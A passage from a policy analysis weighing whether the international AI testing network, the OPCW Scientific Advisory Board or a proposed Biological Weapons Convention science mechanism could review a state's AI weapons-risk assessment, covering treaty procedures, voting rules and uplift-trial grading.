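Regulators in other fields often review one another. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, has experts from some member countries assess other members. The International Atomic Energy Agency organises missions in which nuclear regulators from several countries examine another country's regulator at its government's invitation. In both fields, most people who understand the job do it themselves, so excluding practitioners would leave few competent reviewers. The same is true of AI testing, where most of the other experts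 work for AI companies.

Even with State A excluded, its colleagues still have reasons to be lenient. An institute that criticises State A's biology trial in March may have its own trial reviewed in September by a panel that includes State A's testers. The guidance also recommends the same testing software to everyone, AISI's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, so a flaw in the software or the guidance could go unnoticed in every review.

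The ten members also differ in how independent they are. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that an evaluator working inside an AI company should not be owned or governed by an AI company, have other significant business with it, or take payment that depends on the findings. The letter concerns companies, but its condition about other business also fits governments. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to explore staff exchanges, and they tested a Chinese model together in July 2026. By 2024 Britain also had partnerships on AI safety with Canada and France.

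If the rule also excluded close partners, Britain, the United States, Canada and France could not review a British assessment, leaving six possible reviewers. Only two of those, Australia and the EU, helped to run the hacking tests in 2025. Wider exclusion makes the reviewers more independent but less expert, and the loss of expertise is greatest when the assessment comes from a member with one of the most advanced testing programmes.

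A better remedy is probably to exclude only the member under review and bring in outsiders. Two of State A's eight reviewers could come from universities or from countries outside the Network, and one of them could chair. The letter's signatories also want evaluators to be free to report where they disagree with one another. This would be useful in a small, friendly group, because a reviewer who thought the others had been too lenient could say so in writing. Neither rule would help if governments chose all the outsiders from a list of people they already favored.

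### What the renaming changed

The change of name has both advantages and drawbacks for a review. Whether State A's evidence supports its words is largely a question about measurement, which is now the Network's declared subject. A sceptical government may also find it easier to accept a host with no stated view on how dangerous AI is. But the members now present their guidance mainly as help for the outside evaluators whom businesses and governments will need as they adopt AI. The 2024 statement on risk assessment remains available, but none of the joint risk assessments it promised has been published.

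The members' own priorities have moved too. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, bringing it closer to weapons and crime. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST wrote that the United States takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that its centre would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. Any country advocates for its interests in an international body, but few reviewers announce it beforehand. The statement would make it harder to present a critical review of a file on a Chinese model as neutral, especially as China is not a member.

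*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further and argues that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing, leaving the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". The record supports the claim of withdrawal better than the claim about the Network's role. The American institute helped to lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025) or the third. But the Americans hosted the San Diego meeting, and the 2026 guidance on the common method builds mainly on their draft.

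A review would require the Network's members to do what they have avoided. It would also depend on an American centre that by November 2026 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Without the United States, the Network could still review the other nine members' assessments, but it would lose the country that is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and has the largest body of weapons specialists. Britain may already be preparing for a smaller group. In April 2026 its technology secretary told reporters that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", naming France, Germany and Canada.

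### What a charter, new members and a small secretariat would add

A charter is the most urgent of the three, since it would let the Network receive a file, ask questions and make a finding about a specific state. It could also set the exclusion rule and a voting rule. If adopting a report required two-thirds of the nine members not under review, six votes would be enough, and neither State A nor its closest ally could block it alone. The members could quickly write all this as a political agreement among institutes, but binding duties to protect secret files would probably need a treaty or new national laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the Network as a stage on the way to a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and notes that the institutes will need secure ways of sharing information.

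Countries outside the ten would need a way to join. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers, with core members who vote, associate members who join working groups without a vote, and observers such as companies and universities. These tiers suit technical cooperation, where newcomers benefit from listening, but they would work badly for reviews because associates would submit their assessments to a group whose rules they could not change. A separate review agreement would be fairer. Any state could join provided it submitted its own assessment, and all parties would vote on the rules, whether or not they had a testing institute. However, decisions would be slower, and some members would have little testing experience.

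The ten reviews a year imagined earlier would take 1,200 working days of reviewers' time, or 120 days for each of the ten members, about half of one specialist's year. A secretariat with a few permanent staff could choose reviewers, track deadlines and send out drafts. Adan and colleagues suggested that Britain and the United States fill the permanent posts, joined by one to three rotating members. This made sense for organising meetings, but for reviews it would put the two governments with the most to defend in charge of the timetable and the choice of reviewers. Adan and colleagues also mention placing the secretariat inside an international organisation such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries and which could employ staff independently of any one institute.

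The members could run a trial without any of this. One institute could assess the cyber risk from an open-weight model, which all the others can download, so nobody would have to reveal a company's secrets. Three other institutes could read the transcripts, ask questions and publish their criticism with the first institute's reply. The 2024 statement already provides a basis for such joint work. An institute that won't accept public criticism of its test of an open-weight model is unlikely to accept it for a secret biology trial.

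## The case for an expanded OPCW Scientific Advisory Board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs chemists and inspectors full time, whereas neither the UN Panel nor the Network has weapons specialists on staff. The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty under which 193 states have renounced chemical weapons. In 2025 a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, a standing group of independent experts, studied AI for a year. If states widened the Board's mandate, it might review the chemical chapter of State A's file.

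### What the OPCW already has

Only a few states, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea, remain outside the CWC. Its members include the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models. By contrast, the Network has no Chinese member, and the United States objected to the appointment of the UN Panel.

The OPCW also does similar work already. Governments send it declarations about chemical plants on their territory, and its staff, the Technical Secretariat, check them and inspect some of the sites. In 2025 they made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They also report to member states every year on late declarations and on how they handle confidential information. So they have practice in receiving a government's file, noticing what is missing and following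 up with the government to get it. The OPCW has its own laboratory and works with designated laboratories in member states.

Under the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, restated this rule in March 2026. Five European governments had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also make, and Arias replied that its origin and method of production made no difference. By the same reasoning, the treaty covers a new poison designed by an AI model, even if no government has heard of it.

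The CWC also isn't limited to the "non-military domain", as the UN Panel is. It covers armed forces and intelligence services, and it requires governments to prohibit private persons on their territory from doing what the treaty bans. So reviewers at the OPCW wouldn't have to decide whether an insurgent army or an intelligence service counted as military before discussing how AI might help it.

### How the Board works

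Article VIII of the CWC sets up the Scientific Advisory Board and makes the Director-General responsible for it. The Director-General appoints its 25 members after consulting governments, which may propose names, and the members serve as individuals. They advise the Director-General, who in turn advises the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a vote, and the Executive Council, whose 41 elected member states supervise the organisation between the Conference's annual sessions.

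When a subject needs more time or other skills, the Director-General can create a temporary working group, which may include outsiders, after consulting members of the Board. The group reports to the Board, and the Director-General responds once the Board has adopted the report.

The Board's ordinary session reports follow a similar process. The report on its thirty-ninth session is dated 4 April 2025. The Director-General's comments, the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), followed on 10 June, in time for a Council session in July. Governments can welcome the advice, ignore it or act on it, but they do not edit the scientists' text. However, the Director-General chooses the questions, and governments have no duty to act on the answers.

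### The working group on AI

The Board had followed AI for years before it had a working group on the subject. Its 2018 report to the five-yearly review of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) had a section on big data and AI, and in 2022 it held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. In April 2024 Director-General Arias brought ten outside experts to The Hague. The Board recommended a working group at its session that year (OPCW, 2025), and Arias announced it to the Council in July. In October, 190 people from 46 member states met in Rabat for a conference on AI and the CWC.

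The group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. It had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the Board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a Board member, chaired it, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. The group met in The Hague in April and at the OPCW's chemistry centre in September. Its second meeting, in Shanghai from 24 to 26 June, was at a centre for AI cooperation between China and the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). The European Union and the United States helped fund the work and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, and few bodies concerned with AI and weapons could list all three as supporters.

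The members heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited outside experts, and met by video every two weeks from March to November. They divided into four subgroups. The first dealt with software that plans how to make a chemical and with laboratories that run themselves, and the second with data. The third studied how AI predicts a molecule's properties and combines readings from several sensors. The fourth worked on simulation and training. Every finding required a consensus of the whole group.

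The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), came out in March with 16 recommendations. Most concern how the OPCW could itself use AI. The group wants software that reads and translates governments' declarations, tools that identify chemicals from sensor data, virtual-reality training for inspectors, a secure chatbot for staff, and specialists to run it all. It also wants countries with advanced AI to pair up with countries that have little.

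A smaller set of recommendations concerns risk. The OPCW should keep monitoring AI and automated laboratories, maintain a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software, and draw up warning signs of misuse for national authorities. The group suggested signs such as unusual patterns of questions on a synthesis-planning service, or work on toxic chemicals with no legitimate context. Another recommendation is for the Secretariat to use AI to look for unknown poisons related to known warfare agents, and for ways of making those agents from chemicals not subject to controls. This would give its staff first-hand knowledge of what such tools can do, but it would also produce files that they would have to guard closely.

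### What the group said about misuse

Making a nerve agent has always taken more than a recipe. The group lists the other obstacles as practical troubleshooting experience, access to the ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. AI planning tools now help with part of this by suggesting routes, choosing reagents and adjusting conditions. The group concluded that they lower the technical barriers to planning and shorten the work.

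The best-known example is a 2022 study in which Urbina and colleagues reset a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxicity. The model produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. Nobody had made these molecules. The study is good evidence that AI can supply ideas for poisons, but it did not measure uplift.

Remote laboratories worried the group more. A cloud laboratory is a robotic facility that runs experiments for customers over the internet, and the think tank RAND has identified 15 organisations that operate them. A customer who combined one with planning software could in principle have a complex molecule made without touching any chemicals or equipment. Governments that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity. The group noted that automated laboratories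 remain most common in advanced research, though commercial versions are spreading.

Governments mainly test chatbots and the agents built on them. A reviewer who knew the report would ask whether the chemical chapter also covered specialised planning software and cloud laboratories, the combination that the group thought most likely to change how governments detect weapons work.

### What it said about testing AI models

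The group said much less about evaluation. It took up a proposal from biology for "red-flag" tests, which developers would run before release to check whether a model gives serious help with high-consequence misuse. It wrote that a similar approach may be relevant to companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, along with identity checks on users and filters that block requests for prohibited chemicals. It mentioned Britain's AISI as one of several national efforts on AI security.

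The group aimed these suggestions at companies. None of the 16 recommendations is for the OPCW to test whether general-purpose AI models help with chemical weapons, set a standard for such tests or read the results of governments' own tests. The discussion also rests on published studies, so the year's work gave the OPCW no experience in running an uplift trial.

The group acknowledged that governing the misuse of AI lies outside the OPCW's mandate, but said the organisation was well placed to help fill gaps, for instance by contributing to certification standards. A common standard for the chemical chapter of a national assessment would modestly extend that idea, though the group did not propose one.

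### How the Director-General and governments responded

Arias called the report relevant and up to date when he presented it to the Executive Council on 10 March 2026. He asked that states have it as a basis for discussion, but he could not endorse it until the Board, whose next session was due on 5 to 8 May, had formally adopted it. The Council heard a briefing and statements and took no decision, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

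The statements show how far governments might go. Germany (Korczynski, 2026) welcomed the 16 recommendations and a new post of AI adviser, and looked forward to concrete steps. The EU (Attas, 2026) wanted experts to monitor AI continuously and offered further voluntary funding. India (2026) only took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among member states on how to implement them, what they would cost and how they might affect the Secretariat's structure and priorities.

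None of the three asked the OPCW to look at national assessments of AI models. India was cautious even about recommendations that mostly affect the OPCW's own software and staff, and a review of governments' files would be far more intrusive. Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, is now responsible for carrying out the recommendations. She opened the Conference's annual session in November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

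### What lies outside the treaty

State A's file has chapters on chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons and on cyberattacks. The CWC covers chemical weapons and some biological ones. Toxins, the poisons that living things make, fall under both the CWC and the Biological Weapons Convention, and the CWC's strictest list includes two of them, ricin and saxitoxin. The CWC does not cover bacteria or viruses. It also does not cover nuclear and radiological weapons, because they harm people by blast, heat and radiation rather than by chemical action.

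Cyberattacks fall outside the OPCW's remit, with one possible exception. A hacker who made a chemical plant release chlorine over a town would arguably be using a toxic chemical as a weapon. The working group listed cyber threats to chemical facilities among the new security concerns. The OPCW could therefore claim an interest in that part of the cyber chapter, but it has no particular skill in judging the rest.

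State A's testers probably used the same models, limits on computing power and safeguards for every chapter. If State A sent only one chapter to the OPCW and another body reviewed the rest, it would have to answer the same questions about its methods twice, and the two sets of reviewers might disagree.

### What the Board is not built to do

The Board advises on technology and does not assess governments. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the group's work, Hotchkiss and Mousannif told governments that the group had taken a purely scientific and technical view and that political considerations "rest with the Director-General and States Parties". A finding that State A's evidence doesn't support its conclusion is scientific, but State A would treat it as political. A separate team of OPCW staff has made harder findings than that, naming those responsible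 for chemical attacks in Syria, but the Board had no part in them.

The Board is also slow compared with AI development. Twenty months passed between the announcement of the working group and its report, and adoption and endorsement were still to come. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 within two months. A review would need a permanent roster of experts who could start when a file arrived, with the Board perhaps approving the method once a year.

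The working group acknowledged that the OPCW's core knowledge is in chemistry, while many important advances in AI come from elsewhere, and it called hiring AI specialists critical. One new adviser helps, but the OPCW would still have to borrow AI testers to review State A's file.

The OPCW is also short of money. Late payments by member states in 2025 forced it to take €3 million from its reserve to cover running costs. In March 2026 Arias warned that dangerous conditions, rising travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent his staff from completing the 210 industry inspections planned for that year. Governments already worried about the treaty's basic work would probably insist on separate funding for anything new.

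### Four ways to widen the role

States can give the OPCW a larger role in three ways, and a fourth option requires new decisions only from State A and the Director-General.

| Route | Who decides | What it could authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help on request | State A asks, and the Director-General agrees the terms | A private opinion on State A's chemical chapter |
| New temporary working group | The Director-General, after consulting members of the Board | A template and advice on test methods, but no right to see files |
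| Decision of the Conference | Consensus or, if that fails, two-thirds of the states present and voting | A standing review, with staff and a budget, of chemical chapters that states choose to submit |
| Treaty amendment | A majority of all member states with none voting against, then ratification by every state that voted in favour | Compulsory submission, and subjects beyond chemistry |

Member states can request help under a clause in Article VIII that allows the Secretariat to give them technical assistance and technical evaluation in carrying out the treaty. Ukraine has used it three times for visits about suspected chemical attacks, and the OPCW published the reports at Ukraine's request. An AI assessment would be a new use of the clause, but State A could argue that keeping AI models from helping poisoners is part of its duty to stop private persons from making chemical weapons. The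 Director-General might not agree quickly. Russia asked for a visit under the same clause in July 2025, and months later it was still discussing legal and technical questions with the OPCW.

A new working group is the easiest formal route. Arias created the last one without a vote, and it started work about six months after he announced it. A new group could write a template for the chemical chapters of national assessments, including the planning software and cloud laboratories that chatbot tests leave out. It could also study how to grade a written synthesis plan, where chemists can contribute more than AI testers. But the treaty provides for such groups to make recommendations on specific issues. A Director-General who asked one to judge a government's assessment without wider support would be reading the treaty too broadly, and India's statement suggests that some governments would object.

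The Conference would have to decide on a standing review. It seeks consensus, waits 24 hours if it finds none, and then decides by a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. This is a much better rule for a host than one that gives every state a veto. In 2018 the Conference created the power to name perpetrators in Syria by 82 votes to 24, and 42 votes against would have blocked it. A third of the members, 65 states, can call a special session instead of waiting for the annual one.

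The Conference can set up new bodies, pay for them and change the Board's terms of reference, but only for purposes within the treaty. It could invite governments to submit the chemical chapters of their assessments. A state that voted no would deny any duty to comply. Opponents of the 2018 decision similarly argued that it went beyond the treaty. Afterwards they took part in the OPCW's other work but refused to cooperate with the team set up under it.

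Only an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention could settle whether states have a duty to submit AI assessments. Sixty-five states could convene an amendment conference and at least 97 would have to vote in favour, but one vote against would defeat the proposal. Governments used a quicker procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the strictest list in the treaty's annexes, but that procedure is for technical changes to the annexes, and a duty to submit AI assessments is not plausibly one.

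### State A's chemical chapter at the OPCW

Suppose State A ran a trial in which two groups of 60 people without chemical training wrote plans for making a toxic chemical. Its graders passed 12 plans from the group with an AI model and 6 from the group with only the internet. In its risk assessment, State A concludes that AI doubles an untrained person's chance of producing a workable plan.

OPCW chemists are well qualified to check the grading. If they read all 18 plans and found that five of the AI group's twelve contained a step that would fail in practice, while the other group's six held up, the AI group would lead by only 7 to 6 instead of having twice as many successful plans. They might equally find that the graders had failed good plans over trivial slips, in which case the chapter understates the danger. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 could not have revealed either error because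 it did not check whether answers were correct.

If State A had asked for technical help, it would probably hear this criticism in private and could correct the chapter before anyone else read it. That makes asking attractive, but it also lets State A publish a flattering opinion and withhold a critical one, so other governments would learn little from its silence. The Director-General could reduce the problem by agreeing to help only if State A promised in advance to publish at least a summary.

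With a working group, nobody in The Hague would see the chapter. State A's testers would instead have a published guide to grading, which would improve their next trial. The guide would be less than a review, but it could help every government that tests AI models for chemical risk, including those that would never send a file abroad.

Under a Conference decision, the Secretariat would check the chapter against an agreed template and appoint perhaps three chemists and three AI testers from a roster. The chemists would regrade the plans, and the testers would ask about computing power, safeguards and the volunteers' instructions. If State A had tested only chatbots, the reviewers could report that the chapter was incomplete. State A could reply but could not block publication, provided the Conference had written that rule into its decision, though State A could still decline to send the chapter.

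## The case for a body under the Biological Weapons Convention

Bacteria and viruses fall outside the chemical weapons treaty, so the OPCW could not review most of State A's biology chapter. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) covers them. It took effect in 1975 and has more than 185 member states, including the United States, China and Russia, but it has no organisation to carry it out. Its members have spent four years negotiating over whether to start building one, and a host for biological reviews would probably have to come out of those talks.

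### Why biology may justify a host of its own

Unlike the harm from a nerve agent, an infectious disease can spread from the people first exposed to people in other countries. Testers have also already published evidence of uplift in biology, from AISI's virology trial. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the negotiators on 7 December 2026 that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world might never recover, and that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to get the means to develop them.

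Members of the treaty promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The ban therefore covers such agents even when they are designed with an AI model. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the talks, opened the August 2026 session by citing recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. His remarks appear in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, an independent observer who has followed the treaty's meetings for two decades.

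Article IV of the treaty requires each member to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its territory. A government that tests whether AI models could help a private person grow a pathogen is arguably checking whether it meets that duty. A BWC body would therefore have a better legal reason to read State A's biology chapter than the UN Panel has. Like the OPCW, it would also avoid the Panel's restriction to non-military matters.

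The treaty's meetings bring together people who seldom meet elsewhere. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a briefing on 20 August at which staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would tell member states what their systems can and cannot do in biology. The Network has no Chinese member and offers no such meeting place. However, the briefing was a side event, and the formal negotiations have given AI less attention. The draft agreement's sections on science and verification refer to "emerging and converging technologies" and do not mention AI by name. In November Mariami Khotcholava of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of threats, including those that AI makes possible.

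### Four staff and a conference every five years

The treaty's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a UN office in Geneva. Member states set it up in 2006 with three full-time posts and added a fourth in 2022, but only until 2027. The unit organises meetings, helps governments carry out the treaty and runs its databases. Member states meet every year and take the important decisions at a Review Conference every five years. They decide by consensus.

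Each year, the treaty's members are supposed to send the unit confidence-building measures, which are forms describing such things as high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. The unit's staff collect the forms and help governments that struggle to fill them in. Unlike the OPCW's staff, they do not check whether the contents are true or complete.

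The BWC also has no inspectors to call on when one member accuses another. The accuser can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, as Russia did in 2022 over US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. If State A sent its file to Geneva now, the Implementation Support Unit could do little more than acknowledge receipt.

Scientific advice is almost as limited. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific bodies around the world, notes that the treaty has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions by governments. The council calls for a dedicated advisory mechanism that would serve every member state, whatever its scientific resources. Governments that cannot test AI models themselves would benefit most.

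### The draft science mechanism

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference asked a working group of all members to design a mechanism for scientific and technological advice. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, sets out a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism with three parts. Delegates have since amended the text.

| Part | Members | Meetings in the draft | Product |
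|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | Four days a year | A broad review of the year's topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, whom the Review Conference appoints from governments' nominees | Two meetings of three days a year | Findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | As each task requires | Advice on one narrow question |

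The Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual meeting of member states could assign particular topics within them. The Review Group would write a first assessment, and the Reporting Committee would then study the same topics and write its own report. Experts would work by consensus but record minority views. Under the draft, committee members could come from universities, companies and military organisations, so the committee could include people who have worked on defence against biological weapons.

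Under the draft, the mechanism is "not intended to possess decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy". That alone would not rule out a review, because judging the quality of State A's evidence would not be making policy. The larger obstacle is that the draft gives the experts no right to receive a government's unpublished assessment, put questions to its testers or make a finding about it. In August the chair read out newer wording under which the mechanism would report on scientific developments to member states "upon their request".

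One of the mechanism's listed functions comes closer, because it would let the experts advise on developments in the national and international governance of science and technology, and on how to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. A study of how governments test AI models for biological misuse would fit well. The committee could compare published assessments and point out that the published results for some trials omit the success rate for the internet-only group, or that some governments never test models with the safeguards off. But it would be comparing methods across many countries, and State A could still decline to show it anything.

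The committee would be short of time in any case. Its 25 members, meeting for six days a year, would have 150 working days between them to cover every scientific development relevant to the treaty. Even if biology accounted for only a quarter of the 1,200 reviewing days estimated earlier, the reviews would take twice that long. A temporary working group could supply some of the extra days, but under the draft such a group would answer a set question and then disband.

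Every government, including State A's, could also put an expert in the Review Group. The experts would serve as individuals, but the delegates could not agree on how to protect their independence. On 18 August they debated whether each expert must declare conflicts of interest, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Canada's delegate, a scientist, called such declarations routine. Russia's delegate saw no need for the paragraph on declarations and feared that groundless accusations could be used to block experts' work. India's delegate suggested making the declarations voluntary. The chair asked whether the expert or the government that nominated him would be to blame if he lied, and nobody gave a firm answer.

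Delegates did settle a dispute over how often the experts would report. Russia wanted their reports to go to the five-yearly Review Conference, because the treaty tasks that conference with considering new science. The British delegate objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine their value. According to CBW Events, by the next day a small group under Pakistan had found a compromise in which the Review Group would report to member states every year and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Yearly reports are still slow for AI, but reports every five years would have been too slow to be useful.

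The October 2025 draft would make the Implementation Support Unit's fourth post permanent and add three more, bringing its staff to seven. Those seven would have to run the science mechanism, a parallel mechanism for international cooperation and several databases. In February 2026 delegates agreed on the paragraph on expanding the unit but left the number of new posts blank, according to CBW Events (2026).

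### The separate group on verification

The mechanism's experts would advise on science. Under the draft, a separate working group on compliance and verification, open to any member, would consider whether members should be able to check one another's compliance. This group would include diplomats as well as technical experts, and it would develop measures to build confidence in compliance and to detect or deter violations. Some of these measures could be legally binding.

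Its agenda would include site visits, remote checks, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate accusations, and "options for the possible establishment of a dedicated organization or other international agency". A BWC organisation comparable to the OPCW would be the natural host for State A's biology chapter, because it could employ biologists, hold files and send questions. Compulsory declarations would come closest to a duty to submit an assessment.

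AI assessments would not fit easily into this work. Under the draft, verification measures must be "clearly tied to specific obligations under the Convention", and no obligation mentions AI models. Supporters of including the assessments would have to rely on the general duty to prevent domestic biological weapons work. A government could answer that it meets this duty through criminal law and laboratory licensing, and that its tests of chatbots are an internal matter.

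The timetable is the bigger problem. Under the draft, the group would report by consensus to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. Even if the group recommended an organisation, governments would probably have to negotiate its founding treaty, ratify it and hire the staff. A BWC organisation is therefore unlikely to receive a file before the mid-2030s. Members could call a special conference to consider the group's report earlier, but they would still need to agree on its contents.

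### Where the negotiations stand

By December 2025, after nearly three years of meetings, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events (2025). At the end of the session of 17 to 21 August 2026, the chair announced that 93.5 per cent of the text was either green (accepted in a formal meeting) or yellow (accepted only in informal talks). The updated draft that the Implementation Support Unit circulated on 27 August has 33 pages, so the remaining 6.5 per cent would fill about two pages.

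The percentage measures the amount of text and gives little indication of how hard the rest will be. All the green passages are provisional, since a state may go back on any of them if the whole report fails. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Meyer told delegates that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, and that he had "no doubt" some would reopen green text in December. On the first day of the August session, several delegations that had accepted wording informally declined to confirm it in the formal meeting.

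The unagreed two pages or so contained several of the oldest disputes:

- whether the new bodies must take decisions by consensus
- how much power the annual meeting of member states should have over them
- how far to go in criticising export controls and sanctions, which some importing countries regard as a denial of their right to peaceful technology
- who may pay into a fund for international cooperation, since the United States objected to money from donors that are not member states
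- whether the choice of experts must reflect geography and gender balance

Some of these have nothing to do with AI or the quality of scientific advice, but they matter to State A's file because the members are negotiating a single package. Developing countries want a mechanism for cooperation alongside the one for science, and the drafters have made the two decisions mirror each other. A quarrel over export licences could therefore block the science mechanism too.

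Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was still hopeful on his last day in Geneva, but he warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding" and the members would be back where they stood in 2021. Guthrie also doubted that the 2027 Review Conference could achieve much after a failure, because many governments would not want to spend four more years on a process that might produce nothing.

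The tenth and last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA. The members had not agreed on a final report when it opened. A meeting of member states was to follow from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the 2027 conference, which would have to adopt any recommendations. Meyer had suggested that the conference put parts of the package into effect at once, since members might otherwise have to wait until 2032.

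### The peer reviews that members have tried

Some members have already invited experts from other member states to examine how they carry out the treaty. France hosted the first such peer review in Paris in December 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another in 2015, Germany invited visitors to a military microbiology institute in Munich in 2016, and Morocco held a review in 2017. The experts asked officials about laws and safety rules, and in some cases saw laboratories and talked to the scientists.

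These exercises are the treaty's closest precedent for reviewing State A's biology chapter. They showed that a government can open sensitive work to foreign specialists for a few days while deciding for itself how to protect its secrets. A visit also suits a secret annex, because State A's testers could let the reviewers read the transcripts of their biology tests in a secure room in State A, and no copy would go to Geneva.

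The exercises showed less about judgement, because the host chose its guests, the places they saw and the programme, and a government that expected to do badly could choose not to hold a review. In State A's case, the host would be the government whose claim of "little uplift" was in question. It might invite friendly virologists and no one who understood how limits on computing power affect a test.

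In November 2018 Georgia hosted experts from 17 countries at a US-funded public health laboratory near Tbilisi, which Russia had accused of doing secret weapons work. The experts reported that they had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. The visit may have reassured governments that had no firm view, but Russia kept repeating the accusation. A clean review of State A's biology chapter would probably also fail to convince a rival that suspected State A of hiding something.

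The October 2025 draft would give such exercises more support. It encourages voluntary transparency measures and would have the Implementation Support Unit run an online platform for the lessons learned. The organising states would pay for the exercises, and donors would pay for the platform. The draft states that voluntary activities "are not a substitute for verification", and separately encourages members to try out verification measures with industry and send the results to the new working group. In August, delegates provisionally agreed the whole section on transparency, after a day on which Iran and the United States had both asked for more time.

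Three or four governments could run a small trial on the biological risk from an open-weight model without waiting for the rest, much as the Network's members could run a trial of their own. They could then submit their findings to a BWC meeting as a working paper. No other member would have to approve the trial, but the results would have no formal standing. The trial would also depend on the Network's institutes, because the Implementation Support Unit has nobody who tests AI.

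### What a single objection could stop

A large project under the treaty has failed before. In the 1990s, members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that included declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks stopped. Members did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022.

Consensus rules have produced similar results elsewhere in Geneva. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also works by consensus, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted biology are different problems, but many of the same governments would decide on both under the same kind of rule.

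Under the October 2025 draft, a proposal to review AI assessments could fail at several points. One government could keep AI out of the broad themes at the Review Conference. If AI were included, an expert in the Review Group or the Reporting Committee could refuse to join a consensus on the report, although the draft would then let the majority and the minority each record their views. Any member state could also block a temporary working group, because the draft uses a written procedure in which a proposal passes only if nobody objects by the deadline.

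This is why the words "by consensus" were still in square brackets, which mark disputed text, when the August session closed. Russia wanted to keep the phrase and repeatedly withheld approval of other paragraphs, including one on replacement experts, until the paragraph on consensus was settled. Germany asked to bracket the phrase wherever it appeared, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. Another part of the BWC Working Group's draft contains a possible compromise. It would require the steering group for international cooperation to "make every effort" to decide by consensus, which at least leaves room for another way of deciding when the effort fails.

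Russia and Iran had raised most of the objections in the sessions before August, according to CBW Events, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. The United States can also block an agreement. It alone refused a compromise on geography and gender in the choice of experts, and it questioned the words "legally binding" in the section on verification. An American government that would not accept binding checks on laboratories is unlikely to accept a BWC body's findings on how it tests American companies' models.

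There is a serious argument for consensus. A government that has agreed to a review has a harder time dismissing the result, and the OPCW's 2018 vote left a minority that refused to cooperate with the new investigators. A treaty without inspectors depends mostly on its members' willingness to take part. However, consensus would also let State A veto the review of its own file, unless the members wrote an exception for the state under review. The draft has no such exception because the members did not design the mechanism to judge anyone.

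### Moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol

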